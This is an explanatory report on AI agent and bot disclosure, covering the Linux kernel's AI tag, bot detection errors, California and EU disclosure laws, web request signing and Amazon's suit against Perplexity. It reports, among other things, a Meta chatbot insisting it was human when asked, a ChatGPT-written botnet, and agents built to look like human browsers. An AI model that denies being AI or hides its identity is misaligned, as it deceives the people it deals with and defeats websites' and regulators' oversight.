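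In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner questioned the need for this much detail. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies and that most people outside the core group of contributors weren't disclosing their use of AI anyway. Brauner would have preferred to end disclosure but proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", so that reviewers would still know to be careful. The maintainers adopted the shorter form.

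The kernel developers also argued about whether to have a tag at all. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wanted a "signal" that someone had used an LLM so he could review the patch accordingly. If contributors lied when asked, he said, "that's on them." In the separate discussion of Brauner's shorter line, one participant wrote that nobody could enforce the rule, because contributors can deny using AI and there is no definite proof, even when the signs are obvious. The same participant thought this had probably already happened with patches to the kernel's memory management.

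Others on the list thought the tag recorded the wrong thing. An LLM may have written a whole driver or only deleted some useless comments, and a reviewer would treat those patches very differently. Some developers wanted contributors to use the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, to explain how they had used AI. Another developer answered that a standard tag was much clearer and easier.

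By October, Levin was proposing to remove the requirement. About 10% of the 18,533 commits then in Linux 7.3 carried the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it.

Nobody knows what share of commits are AI-assisted, but a guess of half shows why the maintainers lost faith in the tag. If every tag was honest, then of each 100 commits, 10 would have the tag, 40 would be AI-assisted but untagged, and 50 would be made without AI. An untagged commit would then have a 44% chance of being AI-assisted. The company that He and colleagues studied had the opposite problem, because nearly all its pull requests had the label.

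Kroah-Hartman came to favor dropping the tag. The developer Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations matter even if some people ignore them. That seems partly right, because honest contributors need to know what to disclose. But the tag sent the extra scrutiny to them, when the patches that most needed it may have come from people who left the tag off. Paul Norman, who works on the OpenStreetMap website, had the same problem. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026) wrote that a document on AI use helps only "those willing to be helped", and people who submit low-effort work are unlikely to read it. Norman had considered being stricter with pull requests that fail the project's automated tests, but the data showed that most of the AI ones pass.

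Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported in mid-October that the kernel seemed certain to drop the requirement. By early November, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on the tag. An AI agent still may not add "Signed-off-by", the line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. A person must review whatever the AI wrote, add the line, and take full responsibility for the patch.

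Levin's change left in place a separate kernel document that, as a reply to an earlier proposal pointed out, asks contributors to say when they use tools that generate code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but agreed that the cover letter was a better place for this information than the permanent record of changes.

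That gives the reviewer the information but leaves it out of the log. LPAR, a personal blog, objects that when serious defects turn up later, nobody will easily be able to tell whether LLM-generated code caused them. An investigator could search the mailing list for the cover letter, but that would be slow across thousands of patches. A tag on 10% of commits wouldn't have settled the question either. The maintainers gave up a label they couldn't check and kept the signature, which always names someone they can hold accountable.

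### Guessing which accounts are bots

If operators won't label their bots, a platform or a researcher can try to infer which accounts are automated. For years the best-known tool for this was Botometer, which scored Twitter accounts on features such as their posting patterns and contacts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested it on 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or people. They used three sets of bots and two of people, in English and German, and collected the scores over three months.

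The scores were imprecise, especially in German. They also changed over time, so the same account could count as a person in one month and a bot in another. Even a cautious threshold misclassified some people as bots and some bots as people, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser concluded that most studies using the tool had unknowingly counted many people as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published research had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to people using Twitter in ordinary ways.

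Even a much better detector would wrongly label many people, because most accounts on a site belong to people. Suppose a site has 100,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are bots, and its detector catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It would flag 4,500 bots and 4,750 people, so more than half of the accounts labeled "bot" would belong to people. Readers who filtered out accounts with that label would unknowingly hide those people too.

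Language models have made bots harder to find. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. Yang and Menczer found the accounts by searching for posts with phrases that revealed the use of a language model, such as "as an AI language model". The accounts also replied to each other and shared each other's posts. The best available detectors of machine-written text couldn't distinguish these accounts from people's, so an operator who removes the revealing phrases before posting would be much harder to find.

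People aren't good at telling bots from humans either. For *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner put human participants and bots run by language models on a Mastodon server and asked the participants which was which. The participants knew that both were present, but they were right only 42% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so people probably don't do better now by reading posts alone.

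If an account's behavior looks automated, Reddit may require it to confirm that a person is behind it, though Huffman expects such cases to be rare, according to TechYes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown* (2026). This is a better use of uncertain detection than a public label, because someone wrongly flagged can correct the mistake. But it puts the burden of proof on the person, and someone who types quickly may have to scan a fingerprint or show an identity document.

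### Agents inside people's own accounts

The platforms' labels are designed for accounts that belong either to a bot or to a person. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse don't fit that division. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Such an account may therefore have a human owner who also uses it.

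A Reddit user might write ten comments a week and connect an agent that writes another twenty in her name. As with the finance manager's shared login, labeling the whole account as a bot would mislabel her own ten comments, but without a label, readers would not be told that an agent wrote the other twenty.

Reddit's check wouldn't help much here, although Huffman's announcement specifically mentions web agents. The account's owner can truthfully confirm that a person is behind it, and her agent can keep commenting. The check is good at catching a farm of a thousand accounts with nobody behind them, but it can't establish who wrote a particular comment.

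A person whose AI agent acts through her own account would have trouble following X's rules. X forbids automation outside its official API, including scripts that control a browser, and breaking this rule can lead to permanent suspension. If her agent clicks and types on X's website, labeling its actions won't make them acceptable, and she could lose her account by disclosing the automation. If the agent uses the API, X allows some posting on a user's behalf, such as sports scores on the user's own timeline. But the rules for automated accounts ask her to link the bot to a human-managed account, which makes sense only if the bot has its own account.

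One option is to give the agent a separate account, as X and Discord do for bots. This works for an agent that answers questions in a public channel, but not for one that is supposed to answer a person's own messages or buy things with that person's shop login.

The alternative is to label each action. Libera.Chat's planned bot mode comes close, because it tags messages from the program that has the setting switched on and leaves what a person types in another program untagged. A social network could do something similar for agents that connect with a delegated token naming both the person and the agent. It would label the agent's twenty comments but not the owner's ten, so readers could filter out the agent's comments and still see the owner's.

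But the network can do this only if the agent uses such a token, and an agent working in her browser doesn't. Some comments would be hard to label even with perfect records, such as one that the agent drafted and she rewrote before posting. The kernel developers had the same problem with patches, and a one-word tag didn't solve it.

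## Laws that require a bot to tell people what it is

A platform can suspend an operator who hides a bot, but only a government can impose a legal penalty. California made some undisclosed bots illegal in 2018. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required providers to design their AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are AI.

### California's 2018 law, part by part

State Senator Robert Hertzberg wrote California's law, SB 1001, in a year when accounts he took for bots were attacking his bail reform bill on Facebook and Twitter. Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* (2018) pointed out that he hadn't explained how he distinguished bots from people behaving badly.

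Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a bot's user breaks the law only if several conditions all hold. Suppose Maya, who lives in California, buys and sells household goods on an online marketplace. She connects a personal agent to her account and tells it to reorder things she runs out of. In one month the account makes a total of 60 purchases, posts and messages. The agent's only actions are three of the purchases.

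Under the law, an online account is a bot only if software is responsible for "all or substantially all" of its actions. The law doesn't give a percentage, but Maya's agent took only three of her account's 60 actions, or 5%, so her account is not a bot and the law's other provisions don't apply to it. The account of the Reddit user whose agent writes twenty of her thirty comments probably isn't a bot either, since two thirds is hardly "substantially all". The definition fits accounts run entirely by software, which were the main worry in 2018, much better than accounts that an agent shares with a person.

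If Maya gives the agent its own account, that account is a bot, but she still hasn't broken the law. To break it, she would have to use the bot to communicate or interact online with another person in California, which could be a shop because "person" includes companies. She would also have to intend to mislead the shop about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive it about the content of the communication. Maya wants one kettle and orders one, so she isn't deceiving the shop about the content of her order.

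The deception must also be meant to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. A bot that poses as a lonely stranger to collect personal secrets doesn't meet that condition unless it is also selling something or campaigning.

The law applies to a seller who runs an automated account that poses as a happy customer and claims to have used a kettle for two years, because the seller wants readers to think the account is a person and lies to them to get them to buy. It is harder to say whether the law covers an account that pretends to be human but describes the kettle accurately, because the law seems to require deception about the content as well as about the bot's identity.

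The seller can avoid liability under SB 1001 by disclosing that the account is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Disclosure doesn't excuse the lie about the kettle, which may break advertising laws.

The ban applies on public-facing websites and apps of any size. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote that the law targets platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but that figure is part of the law's definition of "online platform". The term otherwise appears only in a clause that exempts platforms' service providers from any duty.

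### Who enforces it

SB 1001 contains no penalty and doesn't name an enforcer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected in *Siri, Who Are You* (2018) that California's attorney general, and perhaps local prosecutors, would use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The firm also expected the intent requirement to make cases harder to prove. It was unclear whether private parties could sue. Swartz (2019) thought a court would probably follow a 2010 California Supreme Court decision about a labor law that also banned something without providing a way to enforce the ban.

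No prosecutor seems to have brought a publicly known case under the law in the seven years since it took effect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to strengthen the law, doesn't mention any. Some sellers may have disclosed their bots because of the law, which would have left no reason to sue them. People also don't complain about a bot they have mistaken for a person. EFF's Jeremy Gillula told Techdirt in 2018 that enforcement would be difficult because governments are badly placed to tell which accounts are bots. Botometer's failures suggest that researchers weren't much better placed to do so.

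### What AB 410 would have changed

A labeled bot can still deny being a bot. The Senate committee's analysis quotes WIRED magazine on its tests of Meta's celebrity chatbots, which had "AI by Meta" under their profile pictures and a notice that AI generated their messages. When WIRED asked a chef character called Max whether it was an AI, it answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!" It repeated the claim when WIRED pressed it.

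Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), or AB 410, in February 2025. As amended, the bill would have required anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously to make sure the bot identified itself as a bot when it first communicated with a person. The bot would also have had to answer truthfully if asked whether it was a bot, and could not have tried to mislead people about being one. These duties would have applied whatever the bot's purpose, so a prosecutor could have acted against a bot like Max without proving that anyone meant to deceive a buyer or a voter.

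The bill also changed the definition of a bot to cover an "account or application" that a reasonable person could take for a human and whose output came substantially from generative AI. Maya's account is still mostly her own, but her agent could count as a bot because it is a separate application and all its output comes from AI. If it wrote to another seller to haggle over a used table, she would probably have had to make sure it identified itself as a bot. If it only clicked through an automated checkout, nobody would have mistaken it for a human, and the bill probably wouldn't have applied.

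Public prosecutors could have sought a court order and $1,000 per violation. If each person contacted counted as a separate violation, an undisclosed bot that wrote to 10,000 people could have cost its operator $10 million.

The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2, and Microsoft supported it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) warned of "potentially significant costs" to the state's courts from new lawsuits. On August 18, 2025, the committee moved the bill to its suspense file, which is for bills that may be expensive. The committee held it there on August 29, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), so the full Senate never voted on it and SB 1001 is unchanged.

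### Narrower laws for particular chatbots

California has since regulated chatbots one kind at a time. In September 2026 it enacted AB 1609, which covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses may not present the chatbot as human, and must disclose what it is if a reasonable customer would otherwise be misled. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can seek it. The law should take effect in January 2027, since Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) gives January 1 of the following year as the usual effective date for new California laws.

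AB 1609 drops the need to prove intent, as AB 410 would have done. It requires a large shop to tell Maya that she is talking to a chatbot, but it doesn't require Maya's agent to tell the shop's staff that they are talking to one.

Other state laws cover companion chatbots, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) describes as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many conversations. California's SB 243 and New York's S-3008C were among the first, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Under SB 243, operators must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable user would think it was. They must always tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, according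 to Mayer Brown (2025). Unlike AB 1609, SB 243 lets injured people sue. In 2026 California added SB 1119, which bars companion chatbots used by children from claiming to be human or simulating romantic interest, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). These companion chatbot laws don't apply to an agent that edits supplier records or buys kettles.

### The EU's duty to design agents that disclose themselves

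Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act is much broader than SB 1001. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with AI, regardless of intent or the subject of the conversation. The duty falls on the provider, while SB 1001 applies to whoever uses the bot. An operator that builds an agent for its own use under its own name is also the provider, so it has this duty too.

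The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on July 20, give the details. They are meant to help companies and regulators apply the law consistently, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

Under the guidelines, an agent that may deal with people during a task must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. When the finance agent writes to a supplier from the manager's address, it should therefore tell the supplier both facts. The Commission suggests putting an AI label at the top of such an email.

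A provider often can't know in advance whom a general-purpose agent will contact. Under the guidelines, providers should therefore build disclosure into the agent's basic design, so that it identifies itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at important steps, such as when it asks for authorization or reports its results.

The duty to name the person behind the agent may be hard to enforce, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. If a regulator fined a provider whose agent disclosed that it was AI but didn't name its user, the provider could argue that the Commission had added a duty that isn't in the law.

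### What the EU duty leaves out

The duty doesn't cover exchanges between AI systems if nothing in them is intended to reach a person. If the finance agent hands a list of duplicates to a merging agent, neither has to disclose that it is an AI. The duty also doesn't cover software too simple to count as AI, such as an ordinary out-of-office autoresponder. A program like ArchiveLinkBot that repairs links by fixed rules would probably be exempt too, although Wikipedia rightly treats it as a bot.

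The duty also doesn't apply when a person properly reviews what the AI wrote and sends it as their own message. If the finance manager reads the agent's draft, corrects it and sends it, the supplier is dealing with her. It isn't enough that she could have stepped in. Given how many permission prompts Claude Code's users approve, regulators may have trouble telling a proper review from a quick click on "send".

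Providers can also skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. There must be "almost no doubt left", and knowing that chatbots exist is not enough. The exception covers coding assistants available only to professional developers, and office assistants for trained staff who know they are using AI. The finance agent may therefore not have to tell the finance department that it is an AI, but it must tell the supplier.

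### Which notices count

A notice has to reach the person by the first interaction at the latest, and it has to be easy to notice and understand. The guidelines list several kinds that are not sufficient alone:

- terms and conditions or other documentation
- machine-readable marks that users can't perceive, such as metadata
- vague words such as "assistant"
- general statements such as "Services on this website use AI"
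- purely technical descriptions such as "this system uses LLMs"

Signing its web requests or naming itself in its user-agent string does not fulfill an agent's duty to tell people what it is, because only software reads those marks. Whether the agent has to identify itself to a website is a separate legal question. The "automated" labels on social networks might not be enough for AI accounts either. On X, for example, a reader may have to open the account's profile to see the label.

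National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce Article 50(1). The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. This is a far stronger threat than anything in SB 1001, but the duty is four months old, so it is too early to know how strictly the authorities will apply it.

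### Notices that people stop reading

In its guidelines, the Commission advises against repeating the notice constantly, because people get used to notices and stop seeing them, which it calls "banner blindness". One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission calls for reminders where the risk is higher, as with children, financial advice, companion chatbots, or agents whose actions the user needs to control. The system must also identify itself as AI when someone asks or seems confused about what it is.

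A reminder given when a person asks a question or shows signs of confusion seems better than SB 243's reminder every three hours, because it comes when the person can use the information. But a fixed interval is easier to enforce, and it doesn't depend on software detecting that a fourteen-year-old has begun to think of the bot as a friend.

For agents, the guidelines partly conflict with their own advice. If an agent must identify itself to its user each time it asks for authorization, and it asks fifty times a day, the user will see fifty notices. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many permission prompts. Disclosure notices differ from those prompts because they don't require a decision. The Commission doesn't say how many notices are too many. A permanent badge beside the agent's name, which the guidelines also suggest, would keep the information on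 the screen without interrupting the user.

Disclosure notices also differ from hospital alarms in that they are nearly always true. A customer who ignores the usual notice on a shop's chatbot probably loses nothing, since she already expects a machine. Missing a notice is dangerous when the reader expects a person. For example, a supplier who has exchanged emails with the same finance manager for years may overlook a new line at the top of a message stating that an agent wrote it.

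### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a disclosure law also has to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) reports that EFF objected to AB 410 on these grounds, arguing that a disclosure rule for all chatbots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and is unconstitutional. Some chatbots deliver words that a person wrote, such as the prepared answers in an interactive list of frequently asked questions. EFF added that people also write the code of more sophisticated chatbots.

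Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, was more worried about anonymity. People use aliases online to avoid harassment or losing a job, and the group expected whistleblowers to use bots eventually. One of its members had built a harmless bot that posted on Twitter whenever surveillance technology appeared on the agenda of a local government in the San Francisco Bay Area. The bot never pretended to be a person, but the group used it to argue that the law should focus on harmful bots.

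The committee replied that AI has no free-speech rights of its own, and quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote that a toaster has none either. Sunstein added that restricting an AI's speech might violate people's rights, so the committee looked at how closely a bot's words are tied to a person's. A programmer who writes fixed answers controls what the bot says, but nobody chooses each sentence a language model produces. The committee supported this distinction with an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that the Constitution may protect an algorithm's decisions less when they are further removed from a human choice. Barrett was writing about how social networks moderate posts, so the committee was applying her argument to a different question.

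The committee also argued that disclosure is a light burden. Under AB 410, a bot could have discussed anything as long as it told people it was a bot. US courts often review disclosure rules less strictly than limits on what people may say, and the committee quoted a federal appeals court that called such rules "routinely upheld".

The reply is convincing for an agent that improvises its conversation, but weaker for one that delivers a message its user wrote carefully. The committee conceded that some bots might be so close to a person's own message that the bill would affect that person's rights. Amendments narrowed the bill to bots that communicate autonomously and could pass for human, which would have excluded most scripted question-and-answer pages. AB 410 never became law, so no court had to decide whether the amendments were enough.

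The anonymity objection depends on what the bot has to disclose. AB 410 would have required a whistleblower's bot to disclose that it was a bot, but not to name the whistleblower. Under the EU guidelines, an agent should disclose whom it acts for, which could expose someone who uses one to contact a journalist. Enforcement could also threaten anonymity, because an official who suspects that an anonymous account is a bot may have to find out who runs it. Gillula told Techdirt that governments aren't easily able to tell which accounts are bots and that "we wouldn't want them to be".

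### A notice is not a record

The table applies these rules to four things an agent might do.

| What the agent does | Disclosure needed to avoid liability under SB 1001? | Would AB 410 have required disclosure? | Does Article 50(1) require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a kettle at an automated checkout through Maya's account | No | Probably not | Probably not to the shop |
| Haggles with a seller by message through Maya's account | No | Probably | Yes |
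| Poses as a happy customer in its own account to sell kettles | Yes | Yes, if it uses generative AI | Yes, if it uses AI and can respond to people |
| Merges two suppliers in a company's records | No | No | No |

The bad merge needs no disclosure under any of the three, because the agent changes a record without talking to anyone.

Even where a law requires a notice, only the person in the conversation has to see it. Suppose the finance agent tells a supplier that it is an AI, as required, and then agrees to a bad contract. The company's reviewer may not learn the next morning that an AI agreed to it. Article 50(1) doesn't require the company's log to record that an agent sent the email, or even that the supplier saw the notice. The AI Act's logging duties probably don't cover this agent either. By contrast, some financial regulators require flags on automated trading orders, and these become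 part of the order's record.

These laws don't give readers a way to filter out bots either. If a hundred sellers on Maya's marketplace use agents that say they are bots in their first message, she has to start a conversation with each one to find out. She can't ask the marketplace to show only human sellers, because its software can't sort sellers by a sentence in a greeting.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act comes closer to providing a filter. It requires providers to put machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. A platform could use the marks to let readers hide AI-generated posts. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but the Act doesn't require this of platforms that only distribute other people's content. Because the marks cover only content, a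 filter that relied on them would also miss actions such as purchases and file deletions.

An agent that can tell a supplier what it is and whom it acts for could also write those facts to the log. Legislators could require this without adding much work. The log entries would let reviewers find the agent's emails, but they would also create a lasting record of who used an agent to contact whom, so the law would need to limit who may read them.

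## How agents identify themselves to websites, and whether websites may refuse them

The EU's disclosure duty probably doesn't apply when Maya's agent orders a kettle at an automated checkout, so the shop has to work out from the visit itself whether the visitor is an agent. If it can recognize agents, it can slow them down, charge them or turn them away.

### What a website learns from a visit

A visit begins when a program on Maya's computer connects to the shop's server. The server receives an internet address, which it needs to send the page back. The address usually reveals a rough location and the company that supplies the connection, such as a home broadband firm or a data center.

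The program then sends a request for the page, which consists of a few lines of text. One line, the user-agent string, identifies the program. Maya's agent might send "KettleFinder/2.1", while a browser sends its name and version and the type of computer it runs on. Another line returns cookies, small pieces of text that the site stored on the computer earlier. If Maya has logged in, the server can use a cookie to identify her account. After the page loads, scripts on it can report how the mouse moves and how quickly someone types.

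Only the user-agent string is meant to identify the software, and the software itself supplies it. A programmer can change it with one line of code, and the server has nothing to check it against. Browsers have sent misleading strings for decades. Chrome's begins with "Mozilla", the code name of a browser from the 1990s. Websites once used the string to decide which browsers got the full version of a page, so the makers of other browsers copied the name.

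An agent may identify itself as Chrome to avoid a block. A scraper, which copies pages in bulk, may use the name of Google's search crawler to reach pages that websites open only to search engines. Websites can detect the fake crawler because Google publishes the IP addresses its real one uses. Checking addresses can't identify an agent that runs on its user's own computer, because the agent shares the user's address. The check also fails when an operator sends traffic through other people's home internet connections. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for US publishers, complains of bots that hijack household devices as "residential proxies" so that their traffic looks human.

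Sites can also post a file called robots.txt, which lists by name the programs they want to keep out. The file can't block a program, so it works only if the program checks the list for its own name and complies. A program that identifies itself as Chrome isn't covered, because Chrome isn't on the list.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth, the proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force for signing requests, lets the shop check a signature on each request. If KettleFinder's provider adopts it, the provider creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed place on its website. When the agent asks the shop for a page, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the shop's domain name, the current time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It sends the request with the signature, these details and the location of the public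 key. The shop's server fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.

If anyone changes a signed detail, the check fails. The signature covers the shop's domain name, so a dishonest shop can't reuse the request to pose as KettleFinder at another shop. Someone who copies the request could still resend it to the same shop until it expires, so the proposal allows for a random number that the server accepts only once.

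A valid signature identifies the holder of the key, but it doesn't prove that Maya wanted a kettle. The provider can use the same key for all its customers, and an agent that has misread her instructions still signs its requests correctly. To check her consent, the shop would need something more, such as the delegated token that names both the person and the agent.

A scraper's operator can also buy a domain name, publish a key and sign every request, so the shop still has to decide which signers to trust. But signatures let a signer earn a reputation, because other programs can't forge its signature. If KettleFinder behaves badly on Monday, the shop can recognize it on Tuesday even if its requests come from a different address.

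OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests in this way, but many agents do not identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most of its 30 products did not by default disclose to users or outside parties that they were AI. At least six used code and internet addresses that made them look like people browsing. The index describes products around the end of 2025, so more may sign their requests now. But providers that expect websites to refuse their agents have a reason not to identify them, and one such provider, Perplexity, ended up in court with Amazon.

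### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers analyze the screenshots and send back instructions, which the browser carries out. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

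According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025.

Amazon also argued publicly that an app that buys things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Perplexity answered in a post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation" that an assistant acting at a user's request has the same permissions as the user. On that view, whether Maya uses an assistant is no more Amazon's concern than what brand of keyboard she has.

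In court, Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on California's version of it. The CFAA bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. Amazon argued that it had not authorized Perplexity to enter its customers' accounts, even if the customers wanted it to. Facebook's earlier case against Power Ventures supported this argument. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held Power Ventures liable for accessing Facebook through users' accounts. In March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that kept Comet's assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued.

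On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read that word to mean a person or a company. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so they had to decide who had used it to access Amazon. They concluded that the user had, because the user's browser had contacted Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never had.

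The judges distinguished the Power Ventures decision because the earlier court had mostly considered authorization and had assumed, with little analysis, that Power Ventures itself accessed Facebook. They found Comet closer to the browser extension in a case that Facebook's owner, Meta, brought against BrandTotal. That extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The court acknowledged that Comet's assistant does much more, but the developer's servers did not contact the website directly in either case.

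That distinction is narrow, because Perplexity's servers were deciding where the browser should click. EFF, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity, reports that the court did not think this gave Perplexity enough control for the access to count as its own. The court's other argument, based on the rule of lenity, is more persuasive. Under that rule, courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor, and Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability". A customer shouldn't risk prosecution for hacking because she let software compare products in her own account.

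### What the court left open

The appeals court decided only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify an early order. It sent the case back to the district court, so Perplexity has not yet won. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, which lets people sue over civil wrongs. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but warned that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

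The court didn't decide whether an agent must identify itself, because its reasoning depended on whose computer contacted Amazon, regardless of how that computer identified itself. After this decision, a provider faces more legal risk if its agent runs in its own data center and contacts the shop from there, even though the shop can recognize the agent's address fairly easily. The provider faces less risk if the agent runs inside the customer's browser, where it is hardest to recognize. Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that designs like this are less likely to cause trouble under the CFAA. Companies that follow the advice may make their agents harder for websites to tell from people.

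In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could ban shopping agents in those terms and close Maya's account if she used one. It might also sue for breach of contract, which can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. LinkedIn, the professional network, could not use the CFAA to stop the company hiQ from scraping its public profiles. LinkedIn then won because hiQ had broken its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

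Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy wrote, adds that if Perplexity isn't responsible for the access, Amazon may hold the users responsible instead. He worries that people will have to research whether they have permission before they visit a site. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's wishes when Amazon had made them so clear. Website owners need the power to refuse access in order to stop attacks, but they will also claim more of that power than they need.

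Goldman compares the case with a 2007 dispute over software that ticket brokers used to grab concert seats. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, the company behind the software. On Goldman's reading, RMG had kept helping its customers, for instance by relaying their requests through its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. A court might eventually treat an AI company the same way if it helps its users enough, though nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

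### Two bills against unidentified bots

When the Ninth Circuit ruled, legislators in New York and Washington were already trying to require bots to identify themselves. The New York legislature passed its bill on June 5, 2026, less than a month after it was introduced in the Assembly, according to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026).

A crawler is normally a program that visits many pages to build a search index or collect training data. The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) defines the term much more widely, to cover any software that accesses a website, and lists an AI agent, a "client" and a "user agent" as examples. Read literally, the definition includes an ordinary browser.

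A crawler that visits a news site would have to send an accurate user-agent string with the product's name, its version and the company behind it. It would also have to disclose its purpose, including every possible use of the content. Software that does not meet both requirements would be a "stealth crawler", and its operator would break the law by deploying it in a way that would burden the news site or harm it economically.

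If Maya's agent opens a newspaper's review of kettles and sends Chrome's user-agent string, it is a stealth crawler. Serving one page costs the newspaper almost nothing in computing, but the newspaper might count an advertisement that no person saw as economic harm. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, note that the bill gives no guidance on how the state's attorney general would decide what causes such harm, or on what counts as one violation. It is also unclear whether Maya or KettleFinder's provider has "deployed" the agent. The Ninth Circuit had to settle a similar question about access for Comet.

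Martinez and colleagues also doubt that a user-agent string can hold everything the bill requires. That seems a smaller problem than they suggest, because the bill requires only the product, version and company to be in the string. The purpose can go elsewhere, in any format that the publisher can access. But the bill doesn't specify a standard place for it, and a newspaper's server can't act on a statement of purpose that it isn't programmed to find.

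The New York State Senate's original text of the bill would have let publishers sue for their losses or $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The amended bill leaves lawsuits to the attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Publishers could still have a court clerk issue a subpoena, before anyone files a lawsuit, ordering an internet provider to disclose who is behind a crawler.

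The title of Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* is premature, because the bill still needs Governor Kathy Hochul's approval. As of October 13, it was awaiting her signature, according to Martinez and colleagues. If she signs it, it takes effect ninety days later.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), H.R. 9915, is a federal bill that covers every kind of website. Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced it on July 23, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The text, dated July 17, contains two bans. The first resembles New York's and applies to bots that hide their identity or purpose and are reasonably likely to burden a site's technical or commercial operation. The second applies in connection with generative AI and forbids anyone to intentionally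 misrepresent or conceal a bot so that it appears to be a human user, whether or not this causes harm.

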